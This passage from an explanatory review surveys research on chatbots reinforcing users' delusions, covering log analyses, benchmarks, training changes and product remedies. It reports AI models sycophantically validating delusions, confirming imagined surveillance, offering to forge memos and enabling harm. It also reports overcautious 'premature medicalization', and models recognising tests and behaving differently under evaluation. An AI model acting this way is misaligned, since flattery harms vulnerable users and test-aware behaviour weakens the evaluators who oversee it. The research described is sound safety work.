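The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest in the logs. Its accumulated value averaged 1.09, nearly three times the next largest. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this self-influence multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by at least 7.4, while users' influence on themselves reached that level in only 3% of their messages. When the chatbot's self-influence rose, it tended to stay above its usual level for up to 17 of the chatbot's messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after a push from the user.

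However, chatbots don't seem to be much more consistent than people, since the strength and half-life of self-influence are similar for both. Most of the difference in the totals comes from the chatbots endorsing delusions almost twice as often, so that each endorsement came before the effect of the last had faded.

If a typical chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message of a long run, its self-influence approaches 4.0, and it has an 81% chance of endorsing the delusion again even if the user's latest messages are ordinary. After one sober reply the chance falls to about 62%, and after three in a row to about 32%. (These percentages are not in the paper but follow from its estimates.) The effect therefore fades if neither the user nor the chatbot reinforces it, but after a single sober reply the next one will probably still endorse the delusion.

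This self-influence is in one sense an interaction effect, like the persona drift that researchers have measured inside some models. It is absent at the start of a conversation, when the chatbot has written nothing yet, so a test made up of separate single messages can't detect it. But it needs less from the user than the word "interaction" suggests. Once the delusional history exists, the chatbot can keep endorsing the delusion while the user writes about something else, and much of the text it is continuing is its own.

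The model's disposition still matters because it determines the early replies that later ones stay consistent with. If one model validates a theory of numbers in its third message and another questions it, the same degree of self-influence will carry their conversations in opposite directions. Models may also differ in how well they recover from a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing this directly, since most evaluations check only whether a model avoids giving one.

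Researchers could separate these contributions by taking a real delusional conversation and making a cópy in which the user's messages stay the same but the chatbot's earlier replies are rewritten to be sober. Several models would then write the next reply to both versions. If every model did much worse with the original replies, the history would be the main influence. If some models recovered from even the worst history, the choice of model would matter more. *DelusionEval* had newer models continue real logs, but only with the original replies.

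The user also affects how long the chatbot's self-influence lasts. Opening a new chat should end it, at least if no memory carries over, and the equations treat it as ending there. One of the 19 participants got around this by asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasting that message into one conversation after another and refining it along the way. The text came from the chatbot, but the user sent it each time, so any delusion in it would have counted in the equations as the user's influence on the chatbot.

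### What the order of messages cannot settle

Mehta and colleagues describe their results as prediction over time, which doesn't prove that one message caused another. Both messages could have a common cause that the logs don't show. A user who is becoming manic may write more delusional messages each hour and also press the chatbot harder. Or he may hint at an idea too faintly for his message to be labeled, and then take it up once the chatbot states it outright. In the equations, this would appear as the chatbot influencing the user, though the idea was his. The results therefore count against the view that these users would have become deluded anyway, but they don't refute it.

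The equations may also overestimate influence because they include a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Someone who discusses a job application in one chat and a cosmic revelation in the next will produce delusional messages in clumps simply because the topics differ. The equations have no term for topic, so they can fit these clumps only as influence between messages. This probably inflates self-influence most, since a topic can last for hundreds of messages.

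The user's influence also probably fades more slowly than the estimates imply. A claim the user made on turn 3 may still be in the chatbot's context on turn 50. The equations allow each path only one rate of decay. If a user's message has a strong immediate effect and a weak lasting one, the estimate will mostly reflect the immediate effect. The lasting effect may then be counted as the chatbot's influence on itself, even though the chatbot is still agreeing with the user.

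The equations treat every label as correct, but human readers agreed with 75% of the delusional labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages. Gemini's input for each label also included the three preceding messages. If a user replied "yes, exactly" to a delusional chatbot message, the label on that reply would depend on the chatbot's message. Some of the measured link between neighbouring messages could therefore come from the labelling method.

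Finally, 19 people who volunteered their logs after a severe experience can't represent chatbot users in general. Futurism quotes Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, as saying that the findings match the 350 cases submitted to the group, but those people also came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed someone. Ten of the 19 used mainly GPT-4o and one used mainly GPT-5, while the model is unknown for the other eight. Because the analysis uses the same decay rates for everyone, the two people who wrote or received almost half of the messages strongly affect how lasting each kind of influence appears.

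### One and a half million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by studying ordinary use. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several scales. One scale, "reality distortion potential", measured how likely a conversation was to leave the user with false beliefs. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

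Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

These rates are far below the 28.6% of chatbot messages that endorsed delusions in the 19 logs, but the two studies don't conflict. The logs came from people selected because they had spiralled, mostly with GPT-4o, while the Claude rates cover everyone who used Claude that week. The Claude rates also can't be converted into a number of people, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. The 19 participants had 4,761 conversations between them, so one person in a spiral could account for hundreds.

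Conversations were more likely to be rated as potentially harmful when the user seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a crisis or bereavement. This fits the idea that vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour combine to cause harm. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and potential harm from the same transcript, and a delusion may itself make a user look vulnerable.

The researchers had a model summarise 7,200 of the worrying conversations and group similar ones together. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, and outright invention was rare. In one group, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of organised surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users most often sought validation and then built on it, and they seldom tested their beliefs against reality. In most groups, the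 distortion escalated as the conversation went on. When users asked Claude for moral verdicts, for example on a partner's behaviour, the distortion mostly stayed at the same level.

This is close to the loop that Dohnány and colleagues described, here in real conversations with a different company's chatbot. But the evidence for escalation is less precise than Mehta and colleagues' estimates because it comes from a model's summaries of groups of conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn that these summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

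They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got more approval than average. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief did too, which is expected if users didn't know they were mistaken. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI, and it neither strongly rewarded nor strongly penalised the bad replies.

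Among these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. If the new models were wholly responsible, the share should have jumped suddenly, but it rose over several months. The mix of people who rate conversations may have changed over that time, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

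In its summary of the research, Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated" and says that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient". The company has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with users, but the 19 logs also suggest that users have a strong immediate effect on what a chatbot says.

The finding that users sought validation depends partly on how one reads their questions. For the conversations about surveillance, the summary gives "am I crazy?" as an example of seeking validation, but a transcript doesn't record which answer the user hoped for. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT much the same question, and he accepted the unwelcome answer when Gemini gave it.

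## How much does changing the model help?

If delusional spirals come mainly from the model's disposition, giving people a better model should prevent most of them. Researchers can't ethically test this on people, but they can send the same messages to different models and compare the replies. Newer models usually do much better, but the size of the improvement varies by test, and a model can rank first on one test and near the bottom on another.

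### New models in old conversations

*DelusionEval* comes closest to changing only the model. Moore and colleagues had newer models continue passages from real delusional chats, then used GPT-5.1 to check the replies for 16 behaviours, which they grouped into categories. They chose the passages because they contained these behaviours, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary chats.

| Source of the reply | Delusional | Sycophantic | Romantic or personal bond | Facilitates harm |
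|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet its rate of delusional replies fell from 86% to 50% when it answered the same messages again. Part of the reason is that when passages are selected for their bad replies, a second attempt by the same model will often be less bad. The original app may also have supplied memories and instructions that the researchers couldn't reproduce. Almost any model will therefore look better than the original logs, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt. GPT-5.4 gave 69% fewer delusional replies.

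This is strong evidence that disposition matters, since the user's words and the history were identical for both models. The comparison may still favour GPT-5.4 somewhat, because these conversations went wrong mostly with GPT-4o, and the ones that go wrong with GPT-5.4 may look quite different.

Progress hasn't been steady. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%), and a version of Grok 4.20 reached 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a romantic or personal bond in 27.0% of the relevant replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering lowered its rate of delusional replies by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. In one case, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient,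 then treated the conversation as a story in which the user's love had brought it to life.

A model that rarely behaves badly doesn't necessarily give useful replies either. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the test, at 9.9%, and rarely endorsed delusions. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies tested for this, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

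Nor does a better model cancel the effect of a long history. If GPT-5.4's rise of about 4 points per 100 extra messages held over 350 messages, it would add 14 points, nearly doubling the 15.6% and giving back about two-fifths of the gain over GPT-4o. (GPT-4o would presumably get worse with a longer history too.)

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app

*DelusionEval* tested the models through the API, without the memory or other features of a chat app. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT in the app as well. They adapted Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech in which the language model Kimi K2 plays a user and talks to another model for 20 turns. The full test has 30 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness. GPT-5 marks every reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.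 It rates the intensity of each from 1 to 3, and a weighted average of these marks gives a safety score from 0 to 100. The Decoder reports that among the first models tested, in 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek's R1-0528, which at one point told the user to lick a battery, scored 22.4.

Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the opening messages with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply. They agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same using either one's grades or GPT-5's.

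In the app, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on harmful behaviours, counting both frequency and intensity. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal response denying everything. GPT-5 also timed its suggestions of outside help better. Both models made them about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation got worse.

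GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply, and it flattered more often than it pushed back. Its good behaviours were only slightly more common than GPT-4o's, so the improvement came mostly from doing less harm, with little extra resistance to what the user believed. GPT-5's mean score for escalation was 0.28, but the standard deviation across conversations was 0.44, so some conversations went much worse than the average suggests. GPT-5 also accepted an implausible account from one simulated user. After it had repeatedly urged the user to get help, the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, while still sending messages throughout. GPT-5 replied encouragingly.

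Testing only through the API would have made the gap in harmful behaviour between the two models look about sixfold or larger, instead of threefold. GPT-4o's level of harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, whereas GPT-5's was somewhat lower. An API test would also have missed most of GPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help, which were 40 times as frequent in the app.

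The date of a test matters as well. In August 2025, the API model that was supposed to match GPT-5 in the app showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. A difference in method is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5 graded both rounds and GPT-4o's results hardly changed between them. OpenAI had apparently changed the model without renaming it, and could presumably undo the improvement in the same way. (The score above 86 was probably for another model in the GPT-5 family, since OpenAI offered more than one through its API.)

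The difference between app and API extends beyond ChatGPT. In spring 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). One of their nine tests measured sycophancy using pairs of stories about personal conflicts. The second story reversed the moral roles, so a model that sided with the writer both times was following the writer and ignoring the facts. Across all nine tests, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, using the app lowered performance about as much as going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.3. Adding the publicly known parts of the apps' standing instructions to the API requests didn't reliably close the gap.

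The average gap is modest, but most of the tests covered subjects such as science and arithmetic, where an app's tone is less likely to matter. The researchers also switched off memory and personalisation, both of which can make a model more agreeable.

### Scripts of an emerging psychosis

Other researchers write the user's messages in advance, so every model receives the same ones. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 messages each. The user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion, and finally asks for help acting on it. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 2 for confirming the delusion and for enabling harm, and counted how many of the last six replies suggested professional or social support.

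| Model | Confirms delusion (0–2) | Enables harm (0–2) | Suggests support (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Scores varied widely among these eight models, all available in 2025. GPT-4o scored about 1 for confirming delusions, as did the eight models on average. A score of 1 means the model continues the conversation without challenging or endorsing the belief.

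In half of the scripts, the user stated the delusion and the harmful plan outright. The others told matching stories in which the user hid the plan behind an innocent-looking request. Taken together, the models did significantly worse on the second kind, as one would expect if safety training had mostly taught them to respond to alarming words.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored excellently on Yeung and colleagues' test, but in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script it was one of four models that never treated the messages as signs of illness, along with DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Yeung and colleagues gave credit for not confirming a delusion and for refusing to help with a harmful plan, while Sterna and colleagues looked for some acknowledgement that the user might be ill. The user in Sterna and colleagues' script also changed much more slowly, starting with stress, poor sleep and suspicious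 questions about technology. A model could answer each of those questions sensibly without connecting them. However, Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, so a second might have gone differently.

The newer models in that study differed most in what they did after they began treating the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated them that way from day 21 and GPT-5.1 Thinking from day 24, but neither ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. They offered comfort and presented themselves as the user's helper. Claude Haiku 4.5 began advising the user to step away on day 3 and did so on 28 of the 30 days, but offered very little emotional support. Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 days while staying about as supportive as GPT-5.1. The raters agreed poorly about what counted as support, so the exact support scores mean little, but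 the Opus 4.5 results suggest that a model can be warm while still advising the user to step away.

A much longer script gave similar rankings. 404 Media describes a test by Nicholls and colleagues in which a simulated user came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers tested each model at the start, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer.

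*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published by Shen and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry in 2026, tested chatbot replies to single messages. The researchers wrote 79 prompts expressing psychotic symptoms, with topics and severity taken from a clinical interview for people at risk of psychosis, and 79 control prompts of similar length and wording without the symptoms. In late August 2025 they entered all the prompts into three versions of ChatGPT on the web: GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version. Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

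All three versions often gave poor replies to the psychotic prompts. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts with the free version, and about nine times as high with GPT-5. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives a figure of 26 for the free version. This disagreement matters less than it seems because the figures compare odds, not probabilities. If 5% of control prompts had received a poor reply, the free version would have given poor replies to 58% of psychotic prompts using the lower figure and 69% using the higher one, compared with 32% for GPT-5.

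GPT-5 was better than the free version but far from good. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the confidence intervals for the three versions' rates overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. It also notes that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor. If the best model is only for subscribers, they may be the least likely to have it, even though they need it most.

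### What developers change in training

RLHF makes a model more agreeable when the data or the reward favours agreement, so the obvious remedy is to change the data or the reward. A developer could have raters judge other people's conversations instead of their own, or tell raters to prefer responses that correct the user when the user is wrong. The effect may be small, as it was when Bhattacharjee and colleagues reversed the values in their grading criteria.

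Developers can also give less weight to users' approval. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the rollback doesn't isolate the effect of that change. Ignoring approval would also discard information about whether an answer was clear or solved the problem.

A third option is to train on whole conversations. A reply that reassures an anxious user may deserve a high rating by itself but a low one if it is the tenth such reply in a row. Someone who rates single replies can't tell the difference. With longer examples, the developer can reward the model for changing course partway through a conversation, which it would rarely be trained to do otherwise. These examples cost more to collect and judge. The model may also learn to handle the particular conversations it was trained on without learning to detect when a new one is going wrong.

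A developer can also write principles for the model's behavior and train it to follow them. Anthropic trains Claude on ratings from people and on examples it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, and it has published a constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Written principles can require honesty even where raters would have preferred flattery. They need careful wording, because training on a principle like "be supportive" can easily teach a model not to correct people.

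In December 2025, Anthropic reported the combined results of its methods. One Claude model played out worrying scenarios with another over dozens of exchanges, and a third model graded the transcripts. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions than Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier 2025 model that Anthropic had already considered low in sycophancy. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change in training contributed.

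The models did much worse in a harder test. Anthropic gave them real conversations in which an older Claude model had written the earlier replies, and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected for conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it acknowledged significant room for improvement.

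Opus 4.5 therefore seems better at staying out of a spiral than at getting out of one. In Sterna and colleagues' script, where all the earlier replies were its own, it was treating the messages as signs of illness by day 5. When a company replaces its model, a user who continues an old chat keeps the old model's replies in it, so the upgrade should help people who start new conversations more than it helps someone already three weeks into a spiral.

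### The price of disagreement

Anthropic attributes the low figure for Opus 4.5 to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that users could experience this as excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Sterna and colleagues independently made much the same criticism of Haiku 4.5, calling its response "premature medicalization" because it began treating the user as ill when he had reported only mild oddities. A tired person who asks a strange question about his phone and is told to see a professional may stop confiding in the chatbot or in anyone else.

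The same pattern appears in newer models. Anthropic scores its models for being a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In the system card (testing report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more wet-blanket replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September 2026, reports that the model was less sycophantic than its predecessors, but also less warm, less fun and more of a wet blanket than Claude Mythos 5.

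These drawbacks are mostly small and don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, models trained to be warmer became more sycophantic. But a cold model can also be sycophantic, and Opus 4.5 was supportive while sending the user elsewhere.

Needless contradiction is harder to detect because most of these tests include only users who are wrong or unwell. A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would do very well on them. Researchers also need to include users who have an unusual idea that happens to be right, or a suspicion that has some basis. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found needless contradiction in Claude Opus 5 by asking factual questions accompanied by correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

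OpenAI has faced the same problem. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and the company brought GPT-4o back. In October it updated GPT-5 with safeguards meant to stop harmful conversations from escalating. Diel and colleagues note that early independent analyses still found risks after the update. Sterna and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in the two months that followed and found that it comforted the user without ever suggesting a break, which looks like one of those risks. This behavior is also what one might expect after customers had told OpenAI they wanted a warmer chatbot.

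### Why a good score may not carry over

How well a model responds to single messages is a poor guide to how well it handles conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of individual messages that clearly signalled a risk of suicide or self-harm, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. Over several turns, the scores were 56% and 86%. When the models had to continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, the scores were 36% and 91%.

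Training in one area may not improve another. The 91% is the rate at which the model recovered from a bad conversation about suicide or self-harm. The same model changed course in only 10% of the conversations Anthropic used to test for sycophancy. The two sets of conversations weren't equally bad to begin with, but the gap is very large. A model can also become more honest in one way and less honest in another. Mythos 5.1 flattered users less than earlier models, but it was more likely to state things it had represented as false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. Each of these behaviours probably needs its own test.

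Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. Even real chat logs can contain signs of a test. To protect people's privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented ones, some with professional titles that look out of place in an intimate conversation.

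Anthropic lists very long conversations among the things its own audit could miss, and the independent tests have the same limitation. Kirgis and colleagues stopped at 20 turns and used temporary chats, which carry nothing over from earlier ones. Brooks used an app with memory for three weeks. A model that does well in a short chat without memory could still become much more agreeable in his situation, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Jain and colleagues gave it a memory profile.

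Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it is. In a fixed script, the user becomes more deluded whatever the chatbot writes, so a good reply on day 3 has no effect on day 4. A real person might drop the idea after a good reply. Brooks gave up his discovery within an hour of Gemini's blunt answer, but these tests would not measure that benefit. If early disagreement often works, a 69% fall in delusional replies could prevent far more than 69% of spirals, because many would never start.

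Changing the model could also prevent fewer cases of entrenched false belief, because users who dislike the new model's answers can take their theories to another company's chatbot. The people most attached to an agreeable chatbot have the most reason to leave when it changes.

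## What can be changed in the conversation, the product and the user's habits?

If the interaction is the source of the harm, the same model should do less damage when the conversation is arranged differently. Each remedy targets one part of the feedback loop: how the user's wording affects the reply, how the chat history affects the reply, how the reply affects the user, or how long the user talks to the chatbot without involving anyone else. Researchers have tested the first two fairly well, but they have mostly measured replies. We know much less about whether any remedy changes what users end up believing.

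### Asking instead of telling

A user who states a view gives the model something to agree with. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe..."), a conviction ("I am convinced...") and other variants. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 versions, and two language models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored near zero. Replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher, and the score rose with the certainty the user expressed.

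The software can also do the rephrasing. Telling a model to turn the user's claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original claim. On the log-odds scale, sycophancy fell by about 1.7 with a separate model, 1.0 with the same model and 0.6 with the instruction not to be sycophantic.

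Some of this may come from the grading, because the graders looked for things like excessive agreement, and a question contains no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show that the replies became more accurate.

A question can still give away the answer the user wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models agreed 48% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" and 31% of the time when the prompt also named the alternative, Willow. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models seemed to resist leading questions, agreeing less when the user added "right?", but they went along with the preference when the user simply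 stated it.

Parikh also found more agreement with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?", which seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' finding about certainty. But a model may treat "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" only as a question about whether Luna could be better, so the two studies may have measured different things.

Sycophancy also depends on whose opinion the user presents. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions. Opinions that the user presented as shared with the model ("we think") swayed the models most, and opinions attributed to another AI swayed them least. Someone who treats a chatbot as a research partner will naturally write "we". Allan Brooks finally got a frank answer from Gemini when he asked about a hypothetical person who had developed a theory with an AI's help, which is close to the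 least persuasive wording in that study.

Users can also ask for the opposing case. In the number puzzle and the political experiments, chatbots told to contradict or question people lowered their confidence. But a chatbot can argue against anything, so getting a counterargument is not evidence that the user is wrong. The user has to judge whether the arguments are good, and Brooks could not have judged an argument about code he didn't understand.

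A more basic limit is that rephrasing a statement as a question may not help in an ongoing conversation. Dubois and colleagues tested only single messages with no history. Brooks phrased his requests for a reality check as questions, and ChatGPT kept telling him that the discovery was real.

### Clearing the history

Opening a new chat removes the chatbot's earlier endorsements, but not what the product has stored in memory. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models' answers to 200 prompts with and without stored memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, but the models' answers were still judged sycophantic about 30% of the time. The model that graded the answers saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some accidental agreement with them as sycophancy. Even so, the result suggests that memory adds to a tendency the models already have.

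Leaving memory on and questioning the answer works less well. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" often made a model reaffirm the answer its memories had shaped. Telling a small Qwen model to be cautious made little difference. Its overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points when it had the full dialogue and fell by 2.5 points when it used memory software.

Jain and colleagues suggest giving users more control. A chat app could keep the memory profile visible at the top of the screen, show which details it used for each reply, and let people choose how much personalisation they want. Less personalisation would be less convenient, since someone with a complicated illness may not want to explain it again each time.

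Memory can also preserve a correction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested how an earlier conversation affects later answers. With a memory system called Zep, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% if the assistant had pushed back on the user's mistake instead of supporting it. It fell sharply in every system tested if the user had then admitted the mistake. Someone who comes out of a spiral and keeps the same account might therefore benefit from telling the chatbot that the theory was wrong, as well as deleting the old memories. The Zep result also offers some hope that a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, because a sober reply in the record should make later ones easier, although something still has to produce the first one.

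A company can hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it now reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models, but it gives no separate figures for the effect. The nearest evidence comes from the *DelusionEval* test by Moore and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 took over old conversations and endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. Newer models weren't always better, so a company has to test the model that takes over.

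A new model that reads the whole history may start to reinforce the delusion. Without the history, it can give a more independent answer but will lack context, such as the fact that the user hasn't slept for four days.

### Do users notice flattery?

Users' precautions depend on their suspecting that something is wrong. In simulations, suspicion made spirals rare, but many real users don't become suspicious. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student used one chatbot that validated mistaken ideas and another that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the validating chatbot, yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Some had noticed a difference but blamed their own prompts, for instance for not asking for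 alternatives.

These students were novices and often couldn't tell when the advice was bad. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those who used a chatbot that agreed with factual errors came to trust it less. Perhaps they were better able than the students to recognise errors. If so, users will be least likely to distrust a chatbot when they most need to, in a conversation about a theory that nobody else has examined.

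Praise can make sycophancy easier to notice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot praised people, they found it less authentic if it agreed with them than if it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but when its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). A developer who removes the compliments but leaves the agreement may therefore make the sycophancy harder to notice.

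Noticing manipulation is not always enough either. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 young adults pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Only half recognised excessive flattery as manipulative. Across the study's eleven kinds of manipulation, participants preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of the cases where they recognised the manipulation, often because the reply was comforting or convenient. Other participants planned to check facts elsewhere or tell the chatbot to stop. Some were resigned, and one pointed out that users can't avoid something they don't realise is happening.

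Bo and colleagues heard about similar habits from two students, who always asked chatbots for alternatives or drawbacks. Another student had rewritten ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty ahead of validation, but found that the change didn't work.

A better method may be for an app to show two independently written replies when a user asks for a verdict on something important. One of Shi and colleagues' participants read a reply congratulating a user who had stopped taking medication and found it heart-warming. When she then saw a more careful reply beside it, she wondered "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt deceived by the first. Nobody seems to have tested this method on people whose false beliefs are deepening as they talk to a chatbot.

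### Detecting escalation

The product might detect a spiral that users don't notice. A single message may look harmless even when the last fifty together do not. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory. They may help with the handover problem, because they could alert a model to the danger without including the whole story that led to it.

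In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe replies remain. People had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The system covers only suicide, self-harm and violence, so a man who believed he had broken modern encryption would not trigger it.

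Detecting delusion may be easier than getting a model to act on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested models on conversations in which a user became more distressed, with or without a delusion. In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened 67% of the time at the first sign of mild distress, and its rate soon levelled off near its maximum. Two smaller open models almost never intervened. When the researchers told the models to rate the user's distress before replying, even those two rated it as moderate in nearly all the later turns, but they still carried on with the story.

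*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which software scores each of the user's messages for delusional language and gives the model the score along with the message. In one example, a user believes that a website's moderators are secretly targeting him. Given the score, the model offers to explain how moderation usually works and to help him find support.

### Why flat contradiction often fails

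Even healthy people resist being corrected. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people felt more irritated and defensive with the balanced chatbot, which only gave both sides, than with the one that adopted their views. In Bo and colleagues' study, a student wrongly ruled out one of the faults in a program, dismissed the chatbot's direct correction, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. Psychologists call this resistance "reactance". When people feel that someone is trying to control what they think, they defend their freedom to think it.

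A delusion adds further obstacles because it resists evidence and often comes with an explanation for why others disagree. A man who thinks an agency is watching him may conclude that his sceptical brother has been misled or is working for it. He may also come to see a chatbot that contradicts him as part of the plot, and he can easily switch to another chatbot.

Contradicting a false belief helps some people. Gemini's blunt answer helped Brooks within an hour, and in experiments, chatbots that presented evidence lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. But Brooks was already looking for an independent opinion, and the people in those experiments were not ill.

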